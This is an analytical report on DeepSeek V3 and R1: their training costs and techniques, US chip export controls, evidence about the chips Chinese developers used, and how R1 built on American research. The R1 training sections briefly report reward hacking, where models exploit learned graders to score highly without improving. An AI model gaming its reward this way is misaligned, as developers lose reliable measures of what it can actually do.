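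The other problem is that the experts are on different chips, so data has to travel between them constantly. Without countermeasures, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. The H800 made this harder, because its connections are slower than those of the H100, the standard version of the chip. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that transfers data and calculates at the same time, and they limited each token to at most four servers. Even so, they had to set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication.

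V3 saves memory with **multi-head latent attention**. A language model uses all the earlier tokens to generate each new one. To avoid reprocessing them, it stores two lists of numbers (the "keys" and "values") for every earlier token in every layer, which take up a lot of memory in a long conversation. V3 compresses the two lists into one short list and stores only that. This leaves 576 numbers per token in each layer, about 57 times fewer than the 32,768 the standard method would store with V3's dimensions. Other developers already had their own ways to reduce this storage, so V3's advantage over actual competitors was smaller.

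**8-bit arithmetic.** Developers usually train large models with 16-bit numbers. V3 does most of its multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so one unusually large number in a batch can force the others onto a scale too coarse to represent them accurately. DeepSeek addressed this by giving each small group of numbers its own scale.

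The H800 also adds up 8-bit products imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. The engineers therefore moved the running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. They tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. The models' prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

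DeepSeek trained V3 with **multi-token prediction**, in which the model predicts the next token and also the one after it, so it learns more from the same text. DeepSeek found that this raised benchmark scores, which means the same compute produced a slightly better model. After training, developers can discard the component that predicts the second token, or use it to speed up answers by having it predict a token ahead for the main model to check.

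Amodei called the engineering behind V3 innovative, and singled out the compressed store and DeepSeek's use of mixture of experts, which he said went further than anyone's before. Most of these ideas predated V3. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in 1991, and DeepSeek had already used latent attention, the technique that compresses the store, in V2. According to DeepSeek, the main firsts in V3 were 8-bit training on this scale and the new way of balancing the experts.

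### What the figure leaves out

The $5.576 million excludes staff salaries and DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, including the trial runs for 8-bit training. Part of V3's post-training used answers from an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for post-training are too few to include creating that model. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version during the final run, so the total doesn't omit an expensive restart.

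The largest omission is the cost of owning the chips. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's stock vary in what they count. The most widely repeated one, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. Amodei guessed that this many chips would cost about $1 billion, but cautioned that nobody could be certain the report was true. He also corrected his earlier statement in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

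The 50,000 figure probably overstates how much computing power DeepSeek had for training. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and orders for many more H20s, which would have to make up the other 30,000. The H20 is better suited to running models than to training them. DeepSeek also shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, which used some of them for trading. The H100s are the most disputed part of the estimate, because the US had never allowed their sale to China and Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls.

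DeepSeek could have supplied all 2.788 million GPU-hours for the final run in six days with 20,000 chips, or in less than two and a half days with 50,000. A company with that much hardware could use most of its computing for experiments and still publish a very low figure for the final run.

American companies also have far more chips than any one training run uses. The idea that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost its competitors billions is misleading because it compares DeepSeek's final training run with an American company's entire budget. Amodei compared whole companies and guessed that the major American developers had two to three times as many chips as the 50,000 reported for DeepSeek.

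### What R1 added

DeepSeek didn't publish the cost of R1 when it released the model in January 2025. The figure came out that September, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in the journal Nature. The supplement to the Nature paper lists three items, again at $2 an hour:

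| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, the first version | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek used 512 H800 GPUs to train R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours. The reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into a competitor to o1 added only about 5% to the cost of V3, bringing the total to $5.87 million.

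Some coverage made R1's training seem even cheaper than it was. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported the figure alongside Sam Altman's 2023 statement that training OpenAI's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. But Altman was talking about building a model from scratch, while the $294,000 covers only the last stage of R1's training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* included the cost of the base model in its comparison and noted that the total was still well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

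As with V3, the total excludes research. The table of costs leaves out DeepSeek's first trials of its method, which used a smaller model and older A100 chips, and the unsuccessful attempts described in the supplement.

The number supports Amodei's guess in January 2025 that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap." It shows that catching up on one new technique at a favorable moment took little compute. It is weaker evidence of what keeping up would cost once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning, as he expected them to.

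### Was V3 a breakthrough in efficiency?

How much compute DeepSeek saved in training V3 depends heavily on which American model is used for comparison. The comparison most favorable to V3 is with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) notes that Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better than V3, which took 2.788 million on H800s. V3 therefore used about one-eleventh as many GPU-hours, although the paper warns that the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to be precise.

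Mixture of experts can explain nearly all of that saving. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 does. Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as before, the two companies got about the same number of calculations out of each chip per hour. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and clever scheduling seem to have made up for its slow connections and the heavy traffic between experts.

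Mixture of experts was also available to anyone. Sanderson and colleagues consider a 2022 test more reliable than the comparison with Llama. It found that Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, trained about seven times faster than a dense model that did the same amount of calculation per token. Meta had chosen a dense design for its largest model, which made it unusually expensive as a comparison for V3.

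Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a harder comparison for V3, because Anthropic trained it efficiently and it was one of the best models of 2024. Amodei said it cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $40 million, it cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3.

Amodei argued that a saving of this size was to be expected. Developers constantly find ways to get the same capability from less compute, and he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level was falling about fourfold a year. So a model as good as Sonnet should have cost about a quarter as much a year later. He also judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, by an amount equivalent to halving the compute. Multiplying the two factors gives

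4 × 2 = 8

An eightfold saving would therefore have matched the trend, and V3 had probably saved less than that. He concluded that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve," and that the novelty was that a Chinese company had reached it first.

Each number in this calculation is open to question. Amodei called the fourfold rate a guess. A 2020 paper by his team had found only 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms, a rate he thought had since risen a good deal. He allowed a full year between the models, but by his own account V3 trailed by 7 to 10 months. And V3's slightly higher score on Epoch's index makes the factor of two doubtful. Changing these assumptions changes the prediction a good deal:

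| Assumptions | Predicted saving |
|---|---|
| Amodei's: fourfold a year, one year apart, V3 weaker by a factor of two | 8 times |
| The same, but 8.5 months apart | 5.3 times |
| 8.5 months apart and V3 as good as Sonnet | 2.7 times |
| 1.68-fold a year, one year apart, V3 weaker by a factor of two | 3.4 times |

V3's actual saving of 3.6 to 7.2 times could put it anywhere from somewhat behind the trend to two to three times ahead of it. Being two to three times ahead would be a real achievement, and also roughly what Amodei calls a medium-sized improvement, the kind he says every frontier company finds now and then. Even under the assumptions least favorable to his argument, V3 was not a hundredfold breakthrough.

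Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, used standard formulas to estimate how much computing a model with V3's dimensions needs for training. He got about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. He concluded that V3 follows the usual scaling laws but is especially efficient because it trains a very large number of parameters while using few at a time.

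The close match is partly luck, because Press made two errors that offset each other. He assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, when it used 4,000, which made his estimate too high. He also counted a multiplication and an addition as one calculation, although they normally count as two in chip speeds, which made it too low. Correcting both errors gives about 3.4 million GPU-hours, a fifth more than DeepSeek reported. That is still close enough to support his conclusion, because a true break with the scaling laws would have produced a much larger gap.

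### Who gains from cheaper training

Suppose American developers have ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both use equally good methods. If a Chinese company finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the American advantage shrinks to fivefold. But if American developers adopt the method too, the advantage returns to tenfold, and both countries have better models than before.

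DeepSeek published V3's architecture and training process in detail, released the weights of V3 and R1, and put R1 through peer review, which is rare for an AI company. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes one of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati, as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand." American companies could easily adopt whatever methods were useful and keep their own improvements secret.

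Amodei expected other AI companies to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency techniques where they hadn't already found them. He also expected companies to use the savings to train better models rather than cut their budgets. A company that can get twice as much from a billion dollars will usually still spend the billion, because a more capable model is worth so much to it. He therefore thought investors had misread the news when they sold Nvidia's shares.

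DeepSeek put a lot of effort into working around the H800's slow connections. A company with better chips has less need for these techniques, so they helped DeepSeek more than they could help its American competitors and probably narrowed the gap a little.

Some efficient methods also need a lot of compute to work well. Sanderson and colleagues put mixture of experts in this group and say it helps most in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. V3 used over thirty times that much. In their own tests on small models, methods of this kind made results worse at the smallest sizes, while methods that work at any scale reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. So a country short of chips can still make progress through better algorithms, but it may be unable to take full advantage of some of the most powerful ones.

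Cheaper training matters more if the concern is a fixed level of capability than if it is the size of the lead. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, for example, lower training costs bring that point closer for every developer, including those far behind the frontier, even if the leader has moved further ahead.

On Amodei's fourfold trend, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million after two years. A long American pause would therefore let Chinese developers catch up with the paused models even if they got no more chips. This assumes that costs would keep falling at the same rate during the pause, which is doubtful if much of the fall comes from American research (premise 3).

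### What the models cost to run

Developers pay for training once, but they pay for computing every time somebody uses the model. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost as well as performance, although R1 had at first seemed far cheaper to use, at one twenty-seventh of o1's price.

DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in 2026. CAISI looked for an American model that was about as capable on public benchmarks and didn't cost much more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, qualified. CAISI compared the two models' costs on tasks that both had solved. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

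The range is wide partly because the two companies price different things differently:

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the model has already processed | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs more than twice as much to use for reading new text, but only a fifth as much for rereading text it has already stored. It should therefore compare best on price in long tasks where a model keeps returning to the same material. DeepSeek has worked on this kind of efficiency since V3. According to the consultancy Gartner, V4 handles long inputs with 27% of the computing and 10% of the memory its predecessor needed.

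These figures are prices, which a company can set below its costs to win customers. V4's largest price advantage in CAISI's tests was about twofold, compared with 27-fold for R1 in the earlier comparison. The two comparisons differ slightly, because the earlier one set R1 against OpenAI's flagship, while CAISI chose the cheapest American model of similar ability. But by 2026 an American model of similar ability was available at a much closer price.

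## Whether chips still held China back

If Chinese developers can train strong models cheaply, they may be able to keep advancing with whatever chips they can get (premise 2). In 2026 they were still training models that were only months behind the frontier, but several of the best seem to have been trained on chips the US had banned from sale to China. Chip shortages limited training less than research experiments and serving users, which both take far more chips than a single training run.

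### Which chips DeepSeek could lawfully buy

The October 2022 rules blocked a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed of its links to other chips. According to CSIS, US officials expected this to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the limits.

Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew fuses on the A100 to slow the links between chips, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, needed only minor redesign. Officials knew by December 2022 that the US export rules weren't working, but the government didn't ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the year between the two sets of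 rules exceeded $9 billion, though some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

| Nvidia chip | When Chinese companies could lawfully import it | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | until October 2022 | previous generation |
| H100 | never | |
| H800 | until October 2023 | same processing power, slower links |
| H20 | still allowed in January 2025 | much less processing power, but good at running models |
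| H200 | under licence from January 2026 | same processing power, more memory |
| Blackwell chips (B200, GB300 and others) | never | next generation, much faster |

DeepSeek could have legally bought all the H800s it used for V3, as long as they arrived before the ban. By the time R1 came out, the best Nvidia chip it could still buy was the H20. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's.

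### How V3 coped with slow links

The H800 exchanges data with the other chips in its server at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. This difference matters a lot for a mixture-of-experts model like V3.

In DeepSeek's cluster, a fast network linked the eight chips inside each server, and a slower one linked the servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives their usable speeds as 160 and 50 gigabytes per second. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the token would have to cross the slower network up to eight times. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, which cut the maximum to four. The software sent each token once to each server it needed, and the faster network then passed it on to the right chips.

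The faster network is 3.2 times as fast as the slower one, so a token can reach about 3.2 experts on each server without taking any longer. Across four servers that makes about 13 experts, more than the eight V3 uses.

DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of training large models in which several chips share the work of each layer. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so the method works best with the fast links that the H800 lacks. V3's engineers could do without tensor parallelism because they saved enough memory elsewhere. They gave each group of chips a different set of layers and fed in data from both ends of the chain to reduce the time chips spent idle.

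CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that these choices are strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. A company with plenty of H100s would have had much less reason to make them. But the design can't show that DeepSeek used only H800s across all its work, and some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on H100s. DeepSeek's later paper in Nature lists H800s for R1 too.

### The dispute in January 2025

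John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. American companies with plentiful chips had little reason to use them efficiently, while DeepSeek's engineers couldn't simply add more chips, so they looked for better methods. Villasenor expected China to make its own leading chips eventually, which would give it both the hardware and the efficient methods. He also pointed to a black market in chips and the ease of using chips in another country over the internet, both older weaknesses in the controls.

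RAND, Amodei and *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, all argued that it was too early to judge the export controls. The rules had covered the H800 for only fifteen months, and DeepSeek had bought its best hardware before that. The Foundation's paper also pointed out that the rules set a fixed performance limit, at roughly the level of the H100. New generations of chips take two to three years to develop and deliver, and Nvidia had only just begun shipping Blackwell. The gap between the world's best chip and the best one China could lawfully buy would therefore keep growing, while the chips Chinese companies had stockpiled wore out.

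Amodei didn't think the controls were ever meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, and that a trade worth $10 billion or $100 billion would be much harder to hide than one worth $1 billion. All three also wanted the US to ban the H20.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." This is good evidence that the controls limited DeepSeek, although it doesn't show by how much.

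RAND answered Villasenor's point about efficiency by arguing that if having less compute led to better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field. That is a strong objection to the idea that scarcity helps overall, but Villasenor could still be right that scarcity changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. The elaborate way V3 handles slow links between chips suggests that it did. Amodei went too far in the other direction, at least on communication between chips, when he said that the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

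But this kind of innovation mostly made up for weaker chips, bringing V3's H800s about level with the H100s Meta used for Llama 3.1. The controls probably pushed DeepSeek to get more out of its H800s without giving it an advantage over a company that could buy H100s.

Villasenor expected Chinese companies to keep making up for worse chips with better methods and eventually switch to chips made in China. But the Foundation for American Innovation expected the American hardware lead to become "clear and compounding."

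### Attempts to switch to Huawei

Huawei makes China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, the Ascend series. In early 2025 RAND considered it uncompetitive and said it was falling further behind. The Ascend 910B of 2022 was only 1.2 times as fast as the first Ascend 910, while leading chipmakers were tripling performance between generations. Huawei had also depended on foreign manufacturing, with Taiwan's TSMC making at least hundreds of thousands of the silicon dies for its AI chips in violation of US controls. But according to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that a network of over 2,000 companies was working to make China more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

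The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. It kept using Huawei's chips for inference (running a finished model).

Inference is easier than training, but the software can still cause trouble. Chinese companies often run models on Ascend with an adapted version of a popular open-source program. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, notes that this version replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of the features available on Nvidia's chips.

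Huawei made some progress with training in 2026. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. This was a serious technical test because the team updated all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters. But post-training can be a small part of the work, and it took only about 5% of the GPU-hours for V3 and R1 together.

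DeepSeek then began preparing to use Huawei's hardware much more, and on 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its main programming tools. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) explained this as a trade between Huawei, which has no leading AI company of its own to show what its chips can do, and DeepSeek, which "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs." They consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028.

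In November the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to use the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip, perhaps in 2027. If V5 is a strong model, it will support premise 2 much better than V3 did, because DeepSeek could buy more of the same chips without American permission.

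### The chips behind V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek seems to have trained V4 on Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The best public evidence is *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a November 2026 analysis by Will DePue for Unemployment Labs.

The method relies on the random numbers that developers fill a model with at the start of training. A chip generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed. It divides the work among its processor cores, so the pattern depends on how many cores it has. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original ones, which anyone can look for in a model with open weights.

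DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. In a search that large, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random noise. The best matches for six recent Chinese models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above noise. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

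| Developer | Last model matching the older Hopper chips | First model matching Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4 Flash and V4 Pro (April 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3 (June 2026) |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) |

The analysis identifies the chip that generated a model's first random numbers. A company could in principle have done the rest of the training on other chips, though it would have little reason to. The method also can't tell an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't settle the old question of which one was used to train V3. It gives no information about where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law.

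Chinese companies could use Blackwell chips by having them smuggled into China or by renting them in foreign data centres, which the rules on physical exports didn't cover. By June 2026 US officials also feared that Chinese companies had used a gap in the rules to buy the chips through overseas subsidiaries (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*).

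In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Kratsios published no technical evidence, but DePue later matched K3 to the GB200 or GB300, which fits the accusation.

These training runs were small enough to be hard to prevent. DePue estimated that V4 Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000. The error ranges are wide (750 to 6,000 for V4 Pro), but the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, a range that includes the 2,048 DeepSeek reported. At about $70,000 a chip, V4 Pro's cluster would have cost roughly $140 million to $175 million, well under the $1 billion that Amodei thought a country could hide.

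All this makes it hard to say who was right in January 2025. DeepSeek's lag grew from three months with R1 to nine with V4, as people who expected the controls to work slowly might have predicted. The best Chinese models' lag did not grow in the same way. But the companies behind some of those models hadn't stayed within the controls' limits, so their success can't show that efficient methods make up for inferior chips.

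Some Chinese developers apparently did without Blackwell. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba and Z.ai, which have made some of China's strongest models, still matched Hopper chips. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia hardware in it. So Blackwell was probably not essential for training a good model in 2026, though it would have made training faster.

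### Changes in US policy

The US government followed the advice to ban the H20 only briefly. It stopped sales in April 2025 by requiring licences, then reversed the decision in July. After a summit with Xi later in the year, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far better chip. In January 2026 the government began considering H200 applications case by case, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

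Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to hurry the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Deliveries were still negligible in July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. They then rose, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

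By then much of the shortage was Beijing's choice. The Chinese government restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted more computing power. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and several major internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Premise 2 is usually a claim about what the US can stop China from getting, but here China's leaders accepted a shortage in the hope of making their own chip industry stronger later.

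In mid-November 2026 the US government also moved to restrict the renting of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on using them in third countries. Foreign data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Villasenor and the Foundation for American Innovation had both pointed out the rental gap 22 months earlier.

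### How much more compute the US has

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. Nobody has an exact count, so such estimates usually start from the number of chips sold, weight each type by its speed, and add guesses for chips smuggled into China or made there.

The weighting can make a large difference. Of the 50,000 Hopper chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek, 30,000 were H20s and the rest were split evenly between H100s and H800s. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, and by RAND's figure it takes 6.7 H20s to match one. In units of one H100, DeepSeek's stock was therefore

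10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 / 6.7 ≈ 24,500

which is about half the headline number.

Analysts also have to decide whether to count the many chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. According to DePue, the Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwells were going into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance. If hidden and rented chips raised China's total by half, a ratio of nine to one would fall to six to one. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong alone have about 24 times the processing power of DeepSeek's reported stock in early 2025.

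A national chip shortage affects some uses more than others. Training one strong model takes a few thousand good chips for a few months, and even a country with a ninth of America's compute has many times that number. Export controls are therefore unlikely to prevent a Chinese company from producing another model like R1.

Research takes much more compute, because developers try many designs and throw most of them away. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, a smaller advantage than the national one. He thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, a company needs about four times the compute to double its research speed on this estimate. The chip shortage therefore slows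 Chinese research, but by much less than the difference in compute.

A shortage of chips most directly limits how many users a company can serve, because twice as many users need roughly twice as much computing. RAND argues that a shortage in serving also affects training, since companies can use a model's outputs to improve its successors. Better links between chips also help with serving. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek's engineers calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user on a standard network between servers. On Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 Blackwell chips directly, the theoretical limit was about 1,200. But Chinese chips already serve users reasonably well, so Huawei can relieve a shortage in serving sooner than one in training.

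## How DeepSeek followed American work

Chinese developers have used American research and models as well as American chips. The more they depend on these, the weaker the case for premise 3, that China's pace does not depend on America's. R1 is a good test case because DeepSeek published how it trained the model. DeepSeek seems to have worked out the method largely by itself, but OpenAI had already shown that a model like R1 was possible. Later Chinese models probably relied more on the outputs of American ones.

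### Ways to follow a leader

Fast following means reaching a capability soon after a leader has shown it, with help from what the leader revealed. The help can come through several channels:

| Channel | What the follower gets | How the leader could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that a thing can be done | A reason to keep working on an idea that might have failed | Keep the result secret |
| Published research | Methods, and warnings about what didn't work | Stop publishing |
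| Open weights | A finished model to study or build on | Stop releasing weights, though existing copies stay in use |
| Hiring | Know-how that nobody wrote down | Persuade staff to stay |
| Distillation | Another model's answers to train on | Limit who can use the model and how much of its reasoning they see |

A follower could also steal weights or unpublished methods, which would work even for models the leader never released.

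OpenAI had closed most of these channels for o1. When it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. It did not publish the algorithm or the training data, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Competitors learned the general approach and that it worked.

DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after o1-preview. It could move this fast partly because its researchers had already introduced the reinforcement learning method behind R1 in an early 2024 paper on mathematics.

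### How R1-Zero learned to reason

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek gave R1-Zero, the first version of R1, one reward for a correct final answer and another for marking off its reasoning from its answer. DeepSeek did not reward the content of the reasoning.

DeepSeek calls the training method group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each of the model's 16 attempts at a problem receives a reward r, and the method calculates the attempt's "advantage", A, by comparing that reward with the rest of the group:

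A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training pushes the model harder towards attempts with larger advantages, but two limits stop the model from changing too much at once.

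A correct attempt therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer of the 16 attempts are correct. If 12 had been right, each of those 12 would have had an advantage of only 0.58. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem, so it has to be good enough at the start to succeed occasionally. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, the mathematics competition. The method began to work on models with 32 billion parameters or more. R1 therefore needed a strong base model, which DeepSeek had in V3.

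GRPO is a simpler version of PPO, a method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished attempt will earn. This takes a lot of computing power, and the prediction is difficult when the first model may revise its reasoning several pages later. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a small model, PPO did much worse with its usual settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computing power and is easier to use.

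DeepSeek also avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning. In long training runs, models tend to find answers that get high scores from such a network without being any better. A program that checks a number against the known solution is much harder to exploit in this way.

R1-Zero generated roughly 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps. On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics test, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning, and "wait" became especially frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy the model developed by itself. But at step 8,200 the engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both length and accuracy jumped, so the higher limit probably explains part of the change.

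### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek then went back to V3's base model and trained it in four more stages. The table gives the scores after each stage on AIME 2024 and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another AI model judges responses to everyday requests.

| Model | Training | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Several thousand readable examples of reasoning | 59.0% | 50.1% |
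| Dev2 | More reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | A last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The later stages mainly made the model easier to use. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and training on the readable examples had at first made the model much worse at mathematics. DeepSeek says that its own models produced most of the examples and that people checked and rewrote some of them.

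Comparing R1 with V3, the chatbot DeepSeek had made from the same base model, shows what reinforcement learning improved:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (percentile among human programmers) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
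| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% |

The largest gains were in mathematics and short programming problems, where a program can check an answer quickly. Testing a repair to real software takes much longer, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such repairs. R1 solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, compared with 80% for o1. The contest took place after R1's training, so memorized answers can't explain much of the model's ability.

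### What DeepSeek borrowed and what it added

DeepSeek built on a good deal of published American research. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better when prompted to reason step by step. GRPO is a modification of PPO. DeepSeek also tried grading each step of the reasoning, an approach researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere had written about. It gave this up because steps were hard to define and hard to check, and because the trained model learned to exploit the grader.

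DeepSeek's own contributions were the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO and the discovery that rewarding correct final answers was enough to teach a model to reason, without first showing it how. OpenAI may well have known this already, but that matters little for premise 3 as long as DeepSeek didn't learn it from OpenAI.

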